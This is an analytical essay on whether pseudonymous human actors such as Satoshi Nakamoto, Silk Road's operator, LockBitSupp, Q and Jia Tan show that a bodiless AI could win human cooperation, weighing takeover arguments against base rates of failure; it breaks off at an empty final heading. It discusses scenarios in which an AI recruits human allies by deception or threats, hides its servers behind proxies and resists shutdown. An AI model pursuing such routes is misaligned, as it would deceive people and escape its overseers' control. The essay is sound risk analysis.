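# Pseudonymous human actors as evidence of AI's capacity to win cooperation

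## What are the precedents said to show about AI?

A pseudonymous actor is a person or group that deals with others under a lasting online name while hiding its legal identity. Legal identity is the status that lets a person or company own property, sign contracts, open accounts, sue and be sued. Since the late 2000s, a few such actors have raised large sums of money, run businesses with staff and gathered followers without showing their faces. People who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cite them when newcomers ask, as they often do, how a program without hands could get anything done.

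The blog essay *Memetic Judo #2* argues against a serious objection, that an AI living on the internet has few ways to affect physical things and would hardly turn on the people who keep its servers and electricity running. One short reply, which the essay credits to the writer Karl von Wendt, is that a human dictator could not invade a country on his own either. He gives orders and other people carry them out. An AI without a body would also need others to act for it, so a great deal depends on whether it can win cooperation, meaning help that others could refuse.

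Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance, built a theory of power on the same observation in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). In Sharp's account, a ruler has only the strength of one body. His power comes from what others supply, including their belief in his authority, their numbers, skills and property, and the police and soldiers who punish the disobedient. People obey out of habit, fear, self-interest, a sense of duty or personal identification with the ruler, and sometimes out of indifference. If enough of them stop, the ruler loses his power. Critics such as Brian Martin have objected that this makes obedience look too voluntary, since institutions and economic dependence make refusal much harder for some people than for others. Applied to AI, the theory gives the dictator comparison some support because it locates power outside the ruler's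 body, but it also means that the people whose help an AI needs can withhold it. Sharp also assumed that a ruler's instruments are people, whereas an AI needs less consent when software can do a job by itself.

### Five kinds of help

People give some kinds of help easily and others hardly ever, so it makes sense to keep them apart.

- Paid one-off tasks: a stranger assembles a wardrobe for a fee and never hears from the customer again.
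- Money given or invested: someone donates to a crowdfunding appeal, or puts savings into a friend's café.
- Sustained joint work: a volunteer keeps a sports club's accounts for years alongside the same committee.
- Help that puts the helper at risk: an employee passes a document to a journalist and may lose the job over it.
- Allegiance: a party member canvasses in the rain, defends the leader at family dinners and votes as the leader asks.

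The person assembling the wardrobe has to trust only that the fee will arrive, whereas the party member trusts the leader's judgement on matters neither has thought of yet. Helpers also differ in what they know. The *Memetic Judo* essay lists remote workers who don't know their client is an AI, people who believe the AI is on their side, victims of blackmail, and people who want to do harm. A remote worker who thinks the client is human still helps voluntarily, though he might have refused had he known it was an AI.

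A precedent is a pseudonymous human actor's success, cited as evidence of what an AI could do. It understates AI's capacity if an equally skilled AI would win more of that kind of cooperation than the human did, and overstates it if the AI would win less. Assuming equal skill sets aside the possibility that an AI might be cleverer than the human, and leaves the differences that come from being an AI: it has no body, nobody can put it in prison, it can run many copies of itself, and people may treat it differently once they know what it is.

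Five human cases stand out. Satoshi Nakamoto published the design of Bitcoin in 2008, attracted programmers and then buyers to it, and stopped communicating in 2011 with his identity still unknown. Dread Pirate Roberts ran Silk Road, an online drug market, until the FBI arrested Ross Ulbricht, the man behind the name, in 2013. LockBitSupp was the public voice of LockBit, a gang that rented out ransomware. Q started the QAnon movement by posting cryptic messages on anonymous forums from 2017, and some of its believers joined the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Jia Tan spent more than two years as a helpful contributor to XZ Utils, a free file-compression program that many servers rely on, and then hid a backdoor in it, which an engineer discovered in 2024.

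### The argument from precedent

Stripped down, the argument has four steps.

1. A human being won some kind of cooperation with nothing but messages, code and payments, all sent over the internet under an assumed name.
2. The helpers never saw a face or checked a passport, so that kind of help does not require either.
3. An AI with internet access can send messages, code and payments too, and at some level of skill it will do so as well as that person did.
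4. Such an AI could therefore win the same help, and through its helpers it could act on the physical world.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a blunt version of the argument in his 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*, while explaining what harm a superintelligence, a mind much more intelligent than any human's, could do from inside a computer. He wrote that Nakamoto had no resources beyond the ability to post to an internet forum and became a multibillionaire, "and he wasn't even superintelligent". Alexander therefore treated Nakamoto as a "lower-bound" on how bad superintelligent programmers with internet access could be, and Hitler as a lower bound for superintelligent persuaders. Only Nakamoto's case bears on an actor without a body, because Hitler appeared in public and had a party and eventually a state.

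Alexander classes the Nakamoto story as technological manipulation, alongside computer viruses. It seems better classed as cooperation that one person invited through code, since Bitcoin has value because other people chose to run the software, improve it and pay for the coins. The billions are the market value of coins that analysts attribute to Nakamoto. Those coins have sat almost entirely untouched, so nobody knows what a pseudonymous owner could have bought with them.

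The "lower-bound" claim has less support than it appears to. Alexander stipulates that his AI is superintelligent, and if it surpasses every human at programming and persuasion, it already has more skill than Nakamoto. Nakamoto's case does add evidence that text and code sent over the internet can influence enough people to build something very large, which bears directly on the objection that an AI has no hands. But Nakamoto is also among the most successful of all the people who ever launched a currency online, and timing and luck presumably helped him. His success is a lower bound for the AI's only if the AI's extra skill makes up for that luck and for whatever else he had that an AI lacks.

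Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the argument without assuming superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed an AI that can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, with an advantage in numbers. Training a large AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains one has enough to run many copies. Working from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, Karnofsky calculated that the computers used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He estimated that they would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

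Karnofsky compares these copies to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks most people would find that alarming, and so should also be alarmed by the same number of disembodied AIs. He sets aside whether AIs would want to do this and assumes that they do and that they coordinate.

This thought experiment is not based on a track record, and it works by getting readers to notice that the missing bodies would not reassure them. In one respect it also makes AIs look harder to stop than they are, because nobody on Earth could reach the people on the other planet, whereas people can switch off the servers that AIs run on. Karnofsky recognizes this problem. Part of his answer is that AIs could recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. These allies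 would rent servers and property in their own names, so the authorities would have trouble spotting an AI's base. He also suggests other routes, such as fooling the company that owns the servers, and calls the whole discussion speculative. On the route through allies, the hundreds of millions of copies still depend on some people doing sustained and legally risky work for them. LockBitSupp and Dread Pirate Roberts are better evidence on that point than the thought experiment, since both got people who did not know their identities to do such work.

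Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that building a superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everybody. The book's sixth chapter discusses, among other questions, how an AI could threaten people while "stuck inside a computer", according to the chapter's online supplement, *We'd Lose*. A review in The Spectator reports that they accept a new superintelligence would probably need humans to let it work at first, so their story also starts with cooperation.

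Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in his *Book Review* that an AI will be able to get people to do things by paying them. He cites Truth Terminal, a chatbot with 250,000 Twitter followers and a crypto wallet nominally worth $51 million, as an "existence proof" that an AI could find the money. Truth Terminal is better evidence than Nakamoto in one respect, because the actor winning attention and money is an AI. However, a human developer built it and looked after its account and wallet, and thinly traded coins may not sell for their nominal value.

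The book's own scenario relies less on precedent than on the number of attempts. An AI called Sable tries one tactic after another, and Yudkowsky and Soares let many of them fail, since Sable needs only one to work at each stage. Mowshowitz points out that the story assumes Sable's many instances act together, no rival AI is close behind, and nobody works out what is happening in time to organise a response. Under these assumptions, Yudkowsky and Soares do not have to show that any particular person would agree to help.

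Yudkowsky also ran his own experiment in 2002, The Spectator recounts, in which a person played an AI locked in a box and had two hours of online chat to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. The person playing the AI could offer nothing of value in return. Yudkowsky played the AI himself, and at least two gatekeepers released it. He later reported winning three of the five games he had played. The gatekeepers were volunteers in a game and knew that a person was typing, so the results are much better evidence about persuasion through text than about what people would do for a machine when something was at stake.

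### Capability and power

The main objection to this argument is that being clever may not lead to getting one's way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the influential *Superintelligence* (2014), traced humanity's dominance over other animals to a slight expansion of its mental faculties. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in a review of the book that a much larger growth in brains had come before humans appeared and had brought no such dominance. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of online reading-group notes on the book, quotes his review at length. Davis allowed that a supercomputer might stand to us as a man stands to a mouse, but asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" Elephants do not control the lives of mice, even though an elephant's brain is thousands of times heavier than a mouse's.

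One member of the reading group responded that Stone Age humans had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did. Another argued that the great rise in human abilities over the last 20,000 years came from language, writing and accumulated knowledge, with native intelligence playing little part, and that an AI would become powerful to the extent that it acquired these too. If so, an AI that has learned from humanity's writings starts with much of what made humans powerful, but without the other humans who put that knowledge to use.

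In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explicitly distinguish capability, roughly what a system can do, from power, roughly how far it can change its surroundings. They class AI with electricity and the internet, as a technology that may transform society but is not a new species. In their view, the term "superintelligence" conflates capability and power. They argue that human power comes more from tools than from raw brainpower, and that by this standard people with modern technology are already "superintelligent". They infer that people can let capability grow and still restrict power through auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and the rule of "least privilege", which gives a system access only to what its task requires. In a later essay, *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they say that warnings about misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals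 differ from those its makers intended, also conflate capability and power.

Alexander treated Nakamoto's capability and power as one thing. Nakamoto's capability was his skill as a programmer, while his power came from the network of people who ran his software and bought his coins. An AI that matched his skill would still have to obtain the network. Narayanan makes a related point in slides on AI's economic effects: AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. Similarly, shifting somebody's opinion in an experiment falls short of getting that person to work for you for two years.

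Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI and history, goes further in Sharp's direction. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, he argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to collaborate. In his example, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate and that government gives him authority, while the quality of his strategic reasoning matters little. This is a stronger objection to the argument from precedent than Davis's elephant, since a newcomer cannot use intelligence alone to gain an office that others have to grant. But pseudonymous actors are a problem for Patel's argument too, because Nakamoto and Q held no office and had no standing with anyone when they began, and people trusted them anyway.

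Yudkowsky and Soares answer that objections of this kind rest on too narrow an idea of intelligence. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, another part of the online supplement, they write that charisma "isn't a substance produced by your kidneys". They say it comes from processes in the brain, as engineering talent does, and their notion of artificial intelligence includes an orator's ability to move a crowd to tears. Alexander made much the same point in 2016 against people who imagine AIs as nerds. The reply works against anyone who expects AI to be bookish, but it is weaker against Patel, because an orator also depends on the crowd's willingness to turn up and listen. A gifted enough speaker may create that willingness, but how often and how quickly this happens depends on audiences and can't be settled by a definition of intelligence.

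The difficulty is greatest with allegiance. In the comments at Understanding AI, a newsletter, one reader cited the Pizzagate conspiracy theory, the Capitol attack and religion as reasons to doubt that humans form a safe barrier between software and the physical world. Another replied that true believers mostly sustain such movements, and that the experience of joining other people is essential to them, so software might not be able to start one from scratch, but granted that QAnon could easily have begun with a bot on a forum. These are anonymous remarks without data, but the concession is sensible. A few posts can set off a movement whose members then recruit and reassure one another, so the AI would need to supply only the posts.

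Karnofsky and the "normal technology" camp disagree mainly about how much power people will hand to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject "the notion of AI itself as an agent in determining its future", a position that the rebuttal *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes. Companies already sell AI agents, systems that take a series of actions through software tools, such as sending messages or payments. These agents have whatever access their users grant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to limit that access. Karnofsky expects people to grant it freely because doing so is profitable, until AIs take part in running companies and perhaps operate robots and weapons. The pseudonymous actors are poor evidence on this disagreement, since nobody gave Nakamoto, for example, control of physical facilities such as factories.

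The precedents are also poor evidence for Bostrom's strongest claims. He lists social manipulation among the "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, and he counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Silk Road and QAnon fall far short of that standard, but they support the more modest idea that an unknown party can win initial cooperation from people who owe it nothing.

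### Three claims in one

"An AI could do what Nakamoto did" can mean that success is possible, that success is likely, or that an AI would do at least as well as the human. Writers slide between these claims, though each needs different evidence.

A single case is strong evidence that success is possible, at least against the view that nobody can win help without being seen in person. The critics above can accept this. Estimating how likely success is would also require counting the people who tried and failed, and the famous cases leave them out because they are famous for having worked. Statisticians call the resulting distortion a selection effect. To show that an AI would do at least as well, one would also have to compare the human's situation with the AI's.

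Some invented numbers show how far the claims can come apart. Suppose that one in a thousand people who launch a currency under a false name finds lasting users. The one success proves that the thing is possible. An AI with the same skill and the same standing as those people would fail 999 times in a thousand, and it would still be doing exactly as well as the humans. If buyers distrust machines, it does worse than the humans, though success remains possible. If it can make a thousand independent attempts, its chance of at least one success rises to about 63% without any gain in skill. (Attempts that all come from one system would probably not be independent, which lowers the figure.)

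Alexander's evidence supports the claim that an AI could win human cooperation, but his "lower-bound" claim is that an AI would do at least as well as the human actors did. Karnofsky is mostly careful to say that an AI attack could succeed, but he also thinks that a large population of AIs would "likely" find some way to protect itself from shutdown, which he supports with scenarios rather than cases. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that an AI would succeed, because it would be superintelligent and could make many attempts. Critics who reviewed their book for Lawfare list whether a misaligned AI would succeed as one of three open questions on which the book's thesis depends.

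The comparison between AI and humans may also differ across the five kinds of help. A courier who has already been paid has little reason to care who sent the money, but a criminal deciding whether to risk prison by trusting a partner in a ransomware gang has many reasons to care who that partner is. He may want to know, for example, whether the partner could go to prison too.

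## How many pseudonymous actors failed?

On 1 February 2014 somebody opened a drug market called Breaking Bad on the dark web, which people reach through anonymity software such as Tor. It closed five days later, and the owner blamed hate mail and a lack of interest from sellers. Silk Road is famous because it succeeded, so a writer looking for examples of what a pseudonymous person can do online will think of it rather than Breaking Bad. This selection effect makes success seem more common than it is.

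To correct for this, researchers would need to find a group of people who all tried roughly the same thing and count everyone in it. For most kinds of help, nobody has done that. Anonymous markets and crypto tokens are partial exceptions, because researchers could copy the markets' web pages while they were online, and a public ledger stores every trade in a token.

### Anonymous markets

On an anonymous market, other people sell the goods and the operator handles the payments. He holds the buyer's money in escrow until the goods arrive, then passes it to the seller. This protects buyers from dishonest sellers, but the operator can shut the site and keep whatever he is holding, which users call an exit scam.

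Soska and Christin (2015), in *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*, copied the pages of 35 markets a total of 1,908 times, mostly between 2013 and 2015, and noted how each market ended. They suspected the operators of theft in 14 cases. Police seized seven markets, six closed voluntarily, and eight have no recorded ending, several because they were still trading. Suspected theft accounts for about half of the 27 endings they classified. The exact share is uncertain, since outsiders can't always tell an operator's theft from a hacker's. *Survival analysis of lifespans, deaths, and predictive factors of Tor-Bitcoin darknet markets*, an unfinished study built on a table of 87 markets, lists FloMarket as hacked, but Soska and Christin suspected theft. It lists White Rabbit as a scam, but they recorded a voluntary closure.

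Few markets lasted long. EMCDDA's *Darknet markets ecosystem* (2018), a chart from the European Union's drugs agency, covers just over 100 markets up to mid-2017. They stayed open for a little over eight months on average. Seventy-eight lasted less than a year, 13 lasted one to two years, nine (including Silk Road) lasted two to three, and three lasted longer. The average is slightly too low because 14 markets were still open when the agency counted. UNODC's *Drug supply>>Dark Web*, a data page from the United Nations drugs and crime office, gives an average of one year and four months for 2010 to 2023. This average may be higher because later markets lasted longer, or because the list contains fewer of the tiny markets that vanished within days.

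The number of failures depends a good deal on which markets are counted. The table of 87 omits foreign-language sites, shops with a single seller, and sites that had reportedly been scams from the start. Soska and Christin left markets out of their sales estimates if the volume was under about $1,000 or impossible to measure. These exclusions make sense for studying how markets work, but they remove many of the people who tried to start one and failed.

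Early closure is also a poor measure of failure to win cooperation. An operator who steals thousands of people's deposits must first have persuaded them to deposit, and some of the thieves ran the largest markets of their day. Evolution's operators disappeared with the escrow money in March 2015. Abacus had over 70% of bitcoin-based darknet sales, according to UNODC, before it ended in an exit scam in July 2025. Breaking Bad did fail to win cooperation, and so did TorBay, which stopped responding in 2014 after its listings had fallen to almost nothing. At least four of the 16 markets that Soska and Christin analysed in detail never attracted more than a small number of sellers.

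Later operators also had an easier start than Silk Road's operator. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) examined 24 closures among 31 markets between 2011 and 2019 and found that a raid or an exit scam reduced trading only temporarily. The most active users moved quickly to another market. Silk Road 2.0 opened 35 days after the original closed, with former staff and sellers behind it. Much of the trust was already there, so its success is weaker evidence that a stranger can win trust from nothing.

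Anonymous murder-for-hire sites are an extreme case of people paying for help that never comes. Besa Mafia, the best known, took bitcoin from its customers, but investigators have never traced a killing to it. One customer, Stephen Allwine of Minnesota, paid the site to kill his wife, then murdered her himself in 2016.

### A few earn most of the money

Sellers inside the markets, who far outnumbered operators, also worked under assumed names. Soska and Christin found 29,258 seller accounts and reduced them to 9,386 sellers by linking accounts that shared an encryption key or a nearly identical nickname, or that a darknet search engine had already linked. They estimated sales by counting each customer review as one unit sold, so the totals are on the low side. About 70% of sellers never sold more than $1,000 in total. About 2% sold more than $100,000, and the top 1%, roughly 94 sellers, took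 51.5% of all the money. Half of the sellers were gone within 220 days.

Many of those who sold little may have been experimenting, or may have had little to sell. Still, anyone who read only about the arrested dealers with large turnovers would badly overestimate what the ordinary seller earned.

Ransomware shows a similar split. LockBit's affiliates rented its ransomware, broke into companies and demanded payment. After infiltrating the gang's systems, the UK's National Crime Agency counted 194 affiliates up to February 2024, as reported in *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*. Of these, 75 never negotiated with a victim and another 39 negotiated but apparently received no ransom. Up to 114 people, nearly three in five, had paid thousands to join and earned nothing. The agency had a motive to publicise this figure because it wanted to put criminals off LockBit, but it also published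 the breakdown.

Affiliates who failed still count as recruiting successes for LockBitSupp, who got 194 people to sign up, including more than a hundred who never made any money from it. But he is one of the few people in his trade who succeeded, and the affiliate count leaves out those who started rival gangs and recruited nobody.

### Crypto tokens

Token launches are far more numerous, and their success is more clearly defined. Pump.fun is a website where anyone can create a token for a few dollars. When buyers have put about 85 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency; roughly $17,000 at the time) into a token's common pool, the token "graduates" to an ordinary exchange. Marino, Naviglio and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens*, used blockchain data to examine every launch in September 2025. They found 655,770 new tokens from 243,123 creator addresses. Of those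 tokens, 4,338 graduated, or about one in 151.

Graduation is a low bar. Half of the successful tokens reached it within 4.4 minutes, and graduating does not mean that anyone will want the token a week later. Even so, more than 99% failed to graduate. That rate may not hold for other months. *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026), which looked at launches from May and June 2026, found that predictions fitted to earlier launches did not carry over to later ones. It also cautions that many datasets record a graduation only if the collecting program happened to check the token afterward. Reading the blockchain directly should mostly avoid this problem.

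A widely quoted figure for token deaths is much lower. In *Dead Coins*, a study for the data company CoinGecko, Lee reports that 53.2% of the cryptocurrencies on its GeckoTerminal service between July 2021 and the end of 2025 were no longer trading. Lee counted only tokens with at least one trade and, for Pump.fun, only those that had graduated. The second rule excludes about 651,000 launches from September 2025 alone, more than the total number of dead coins Lee records for 2021, 2022 and 2023 (about 461,000). The failure rate for launching a token is a little over half or more than 99%, depending on which tokens are counted.

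Many tokens were never meant to last. Marino and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that about 88% of tokens launched in late 2024 on Uniswap v2, a decentralised exchange, were manipulation schemes. Some of these use contracts that let people buy but not sell. Their creators wanted quick money and often got it, so a fraudulent token, like an exit scam, may be a success for the person behind it. It's hard to know how many of the dead tokens were successes in this sense.

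### What nobody counted

Unlike these pools, most attempts to win allegiance leave no records. Before Q, other anonymous posters on 4chan, the forum where Q began, also claimed to be government insiders, with names such as FBIAnon and CIAAnon. A few researchers remember them, but nobody has a list of everyone who tried this and got no replies. Failed attempts at sustained joint work are also hard to count. A person who offered fixes to free software under a false name, hoping to be trusted with it, and gave up after a month would look like any other volunteer who lost interest.

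When a project is secret, its successes can go unrecorded as well as its failures. An engineer discovered Jia Tan's backdoor while investigating why logins had become slightly slow. If another pseudonymous contributor has planted a backdoor that nobody has found, that person has done better than Jia Tan but isn't counted. So the known cases of covert help could overstate or understate the rate of success, and their number sets no upper limit on how many successes there have been.

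### One attempt and many

One success shows that a pseudonymous actor can succeed, but estimating how often they do requires knowing how many tried. If one person out of *N* succeeded, the simplest estimate of each person's chance is 1/*N*, though with only one success, the true chance could easily be several times higher or lower.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In the earlier example of currency launches, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37, which gives the 63% chance of at least one success.

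| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 151 (Pump.fun, September 2025) | 0.7% | 6.4% | 49% | 99.9% |

The precedents are weak evidence about one AI making one attempt, because its chance of success is only *p*, however famous the one human who succeeded. They are much better evidence about an AI that can try many times. If *p* is 1/*N* and the AI makes *N* attempts, the formula gives about a 63% chance of at least one success for any large *N*. An AI of ordinary skill would then have a better than even chance of matching the precedent if it made about as many attempts as all the humans combined. How much effort that takes depends on the kind of help. A token costs a few dollars to launch, and some Pump.fun creators issued more than 2,000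 in a month. Jia Tan's approach took more than two years of convincing work on one project, and the number of projects worth attacking is limited.

All of this assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, and human attempts have not. The EMCDDA chart lists nine markets that one police operation, Onymous, shut down in November 2014. If one AI's attempts tended to fail together, a thousand of them would be little more likely to produce a success than one. Targets may also learn from earlier failures, which would lower *p* for later attempts.

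### Would an AI be an average entrant?

People who expect very capable AI can reply that the pool is full of people who were lazy, unskilled or dishonest, and that an AI that surpassed all of them would not be a random draw from it. This is partly right. A joke token made in two minutes is little evidence about a determined attempt to build a currency, so the Pump.fun rate is probably too pessimistic for anyone serious.

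Marino and colleagues have some evidence on how much skill helps. They used the first half of September to pick out the creators with the best records, requiring at least 50 tokens each. The top ten had graduated between 2% and 8% of their tokens, several times the normal rate. In the second half of the month, the top hundred creators launched about 7,200 tokens and roughly 0.5% graduated, slightly less than the 0.6% for tokens in general, so their earlier records did not predict better results. Among tokens that had drawn most of the money they needed, theirs graduated more often than others (75% against 64%), but that rests on 51 tokens.

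Memecoins may be closer to a lottery than most of what pseudonymous actors do. About a quarter of the sellers Soska and Christin studied stayed in business for years, which looks less like luck. In *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?*, Cuevas and Christin (2024) found that sellers' reputations on anonymous online markets, though crude, help to identify potentially dishonest sellers, so a seller's conduct matters there too. An AI's skill would presumably count for more in that kind of work than in launching tokens.

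But the reply also makes the argument depend on how much skill improves the chance of success. If that chance is one in a thousand, a tenfold improvement raises it to 1% for a single attempt, and skill would have to raise it 500-fold to reach 50%. Evidence for so large an effect would have to come from somewhere other than Nakamoto, whose success would then hardly matter to the argument.

For an AI exactly as able as Nakamoto, the right comparison is with people of similar ability who tried to create digital money. Only a handful are known. David Chaum's company DigiCash went bankrupt in 1998, and neither Wei Dai's b-money nor Nick Szabo's bit gold got beyond a proposal. One success in four would suggest odds far better than one in a thousand, but four cases are weak evidence, and Nakamoto, who came last, could build on the others' ideas.

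## What made the successful ones succeed?

Nakamoto found helpers, while most people who launched a currency under a false name did not. Failure rates cannot explain the difference, but comparing the famous cases may help if we ask the same questions about each. What did the actor offer, and how could strangers check it? Who did the work that required a real name or a physical presence? What did the actor lose by hiding, and how did it end?

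A sixth case belongs beside Nakamoto, Dread Pirate Roberts, LockBitSupp, Q and Jia Tan. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, handlers on the messaging app Telegram have paid strangers in Europe to photograph military sites, spray graffiti or start fires. Security services attribute many of these jobs to Russian intelligence. The handlers are many people, but they matter here because they mainly want physical acts.

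### Satoshi Nakamoto

Nakamoto offered free software and the chance to own coins that at first had no price. Strangers could use the software without believing anything about him. Programmers could read the code, and computers across the network kept their own copies of the blockchain, the record of all transactions, so a dishonest entry in one copy would not have matched the others.

The best record of why somebody helped Nakamoto comes from Martti Malmi, a second-year student at the Helsinki University of Technology who posted on the forum anti-state.com. Malmi emailed Nakamoto in 2009 to offer his help. In a reply archived as Bitcoin Institute's *Re: Bitcoin* (2009), Nakamoto said that Malmi's understanding of the project was "spot on". He admitted that he was not much of a writer himself and asked Malmi to write the website and an FAQ. Malmi later became the first person besides Nakamoto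 who could change the code directly, and he ran the bitcoin.org website, according to Bitcoin Archive's *Satoshi ↔ Martti Malmi Correspondence*.

Money can hardly have been Malmi's main motive, though he may have hoped the coins would rise in value. In the first known sale of bitcoin for ordinary currency, he received $5.02 for 5,050 coins, or about a tenth of a cent each, according to Bitcoin Archive. The buyer paid through PayPal, so someone with an ordinary account had to receive the money.

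Hiding his identity caused Nakamoto few problems while Bitcoin was small, although other people had to represent it in public. After he stepped away in 2011, it also meant that anyone could claim to be him. Fortune (2024) reported that Malmi's 260 emails with Nakamoto came to light because Craig Wright was claiming in a UK trial to be Bitcoin's creator.

### Dread Pirate Roberts

Silk Road let people buy drugs without meeting a dealer, and it brought dealers customers. For *Traveling the Silk Road* (2012), the computer scientist Nicolas Christin copied the site almost daily for about six months and saw the number of active sellers grow from 220 in November 2011 to 564 the following July. Buyers could not inspect anything before they paid, but the site required them to pay into escrow and asked them to rate the seller afterwards. When the site stopped showing ratings for individual items in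 March 2012, buyers protested that they needed those ratings to buy with confidence, and the operators restored them within a week.

Christin found that 97.8% of about 185,000 ratings gave four or five points out of five. He warned against reading much into this, because people rate almost everything highly online (over 99% of ratings in a study of eBay were positive) and because he suspected most scams happened in deals outside escrow, which left no ratings. Better evidence comes from an undercover agent who ordered drugs 52 times from 40 dealers. According to IBTimes UK's *Silk Road mole*, all but one order arrived as advertised.

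Users also had to know that an announcement really came from the operator. Ross Ulbricht signed his posts with a private key that only he held, and anyone could test the signature with a matching public key, according to *United States of America v. Ulbricht*, Judge Gerard Lynch's (2017) appeals court opinion upholding his conviction. Ulbricht kept the same pair of keys for as long as he ran the site. His pseudonym, Dread Pirate Roberts, instead suggested a series of operators, since the title passes from one pirate to the next in *The Princess Bride*. Prosecutors argued that Ulbricht chose it to support a cover story that he had sold the business.

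He paid his administrators and forum moderators between $50,000 and $75,000 a year, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He made them prove their identities before he hired them, Business Insider reported from the trial, but he did not tell them his own. One moderator, an Australian, stayed from January 2013 until the site closed that October, and later pleaded guilty, according to the DEA's *Australian Man Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court* (2015). These people accepted serious legal risk for a boss they knew only by a pseudonym, but he paid them regularly.

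Hiding hurt Ulbricht badly. Because he met almost nobody, he could not tell that a federal agent had taken over the account of one of his support staff. He paid $650,000 in bitcoin for five murders that, as far as anybody can tell, never took place. Prosecutors thought the man he paid had tricked him. He also lied to Richard Bates, a friend who had helped with the programming, telling him he had sold the site. He was arrested in October 2013 and later sentenced to life in prison. Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

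### LockBitSupp

LockBitSupp offered criminals working software and let them keep most of the money it brought in. American prosecutors say that a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, ran the LockBit gang from September 2019 and typically kept 20% of each ransom, leaving the rest to affiliates (Krebs on Security, 2024). By the government's figures, he received more than $100 million of roughly $500 million in ransoms.

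Affiliates could check whether LockBitSupp's software worked but not whether he was honest. The payment arrangements made his honesty less important. According to a 2023 advisory from American and allied cyber agencies, affiliates collected the ransom themselves and then sent LockBitSupp his share, whereas other gangs usually took their own share first. So LockBitSupp, despite his famous name, had to trust unknown criminals to pay him. He still charged them to join, though many never earned anything.

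He promoted the name as a company promotes a brand. According to the same advisory, he offered $1 million to anyone who could identify him. As far as is known, hardly anyone with a public name or physical presence helped him, because affiliates hid too and both the work and the payments took place online. Hiding presumably made it harder to discipline partners who cheated, since he could not sue them and had to rely on their wanting to use LockBit again. Police disrupted the gang in February 2024, and prosecutors published Khoroshev's name that May.

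### Q

Q had no product and paid nobody. Posing as a senior government insider, Q posted about 5,000 messages on anonymous forums between October 2017 and December 2020, according to Brandeis University's *Code Words and Crumbs*. In it, the researcher Janet McIntosh says Q was probably more than one person. Readers could check Q's predictions, and early ones failed. *Expressions of Belief in the QAnon Conspiracy Movement* examines 3,251 replies posted over three days in November 2017, while those predictions were failing. The repliers were believers, sceptics or people who treated it as a role-playing game, so Q did not need to convince everyone.

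Q gave readers something to do. The messages were vague, and followers combined them with their own research to make what they called proofs. The Columbia Journalism Review describes one proof that combined six messages to argue that a missile attack on the president's plane had failed in June 2018. If Q returned to a thread and approved an interpretation, it became canon. Followers therefore did most of the writing, and any correct guess they made could count in Q's favour.

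Q's identity was also uncertain. The forums had no accounts, so posts could be linked only by a tripcode, a short, insecure code made from a password. Followers built websites to collect the genuine messages, but the sites often disagree about which ones are genuine. Writing habits also differ across the five most common tripcodes.

Named people with audiences spread Q's messages further. NBC News reported in 2018 that two forum moderators and a little-known YouTuber had brought Q to YouTube and Reddit, where far more people could see it. Anonymity did Q very little harm and was probably necessary, since a named insider would have had to show that he held the job he claimed. Q's regular messages stopped a month before the Capitol attack, but the movement continued.

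### Jia Tan

Jia Tan offered free labour to Lasse Collin, who had maintained XZ Utils for many years as an unpaid hobby and had too little time for it. Collin could judge each proposed change by reading it. Russ Cox (2024), in *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, reconstructed the approach from public emails and code. Jia Tan sent the first harmless change in October 2021, and Collin had accepted four by the following April. Then people using names such as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began to complain on the project's mailing list about slow progress, and in June they pressed Collin to hand over to a new maintainer. Their email addresses appear nowhere else online. Cox thinks they were probably fakes meant to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control, and he concludes that the pressure worked.

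Cox's timeline makes it hard to tell how much the pressure mattered. On 19 May 2022 Collin wrote that Jia Tan had helped him privately and might have a bigger role in the future. Kumar had complained once by then, but the harshest messages came in June. Perhaps Jia Tan's work had already persuaded Collin, and the complaints sped up his decision. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and by March 2023 was publishing new versions.

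From then on, Jia Tan could draw on Collin's reputation. The maintainers of Linux systems such as Debian and Fedora distributed XZ because it was an established project, and they had no reason to ask who had written the latest version. Hiding mainly required time. The approach ended in March 2024, when the engineer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor about a month after it went in. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind the name.

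### The Telegram handlers

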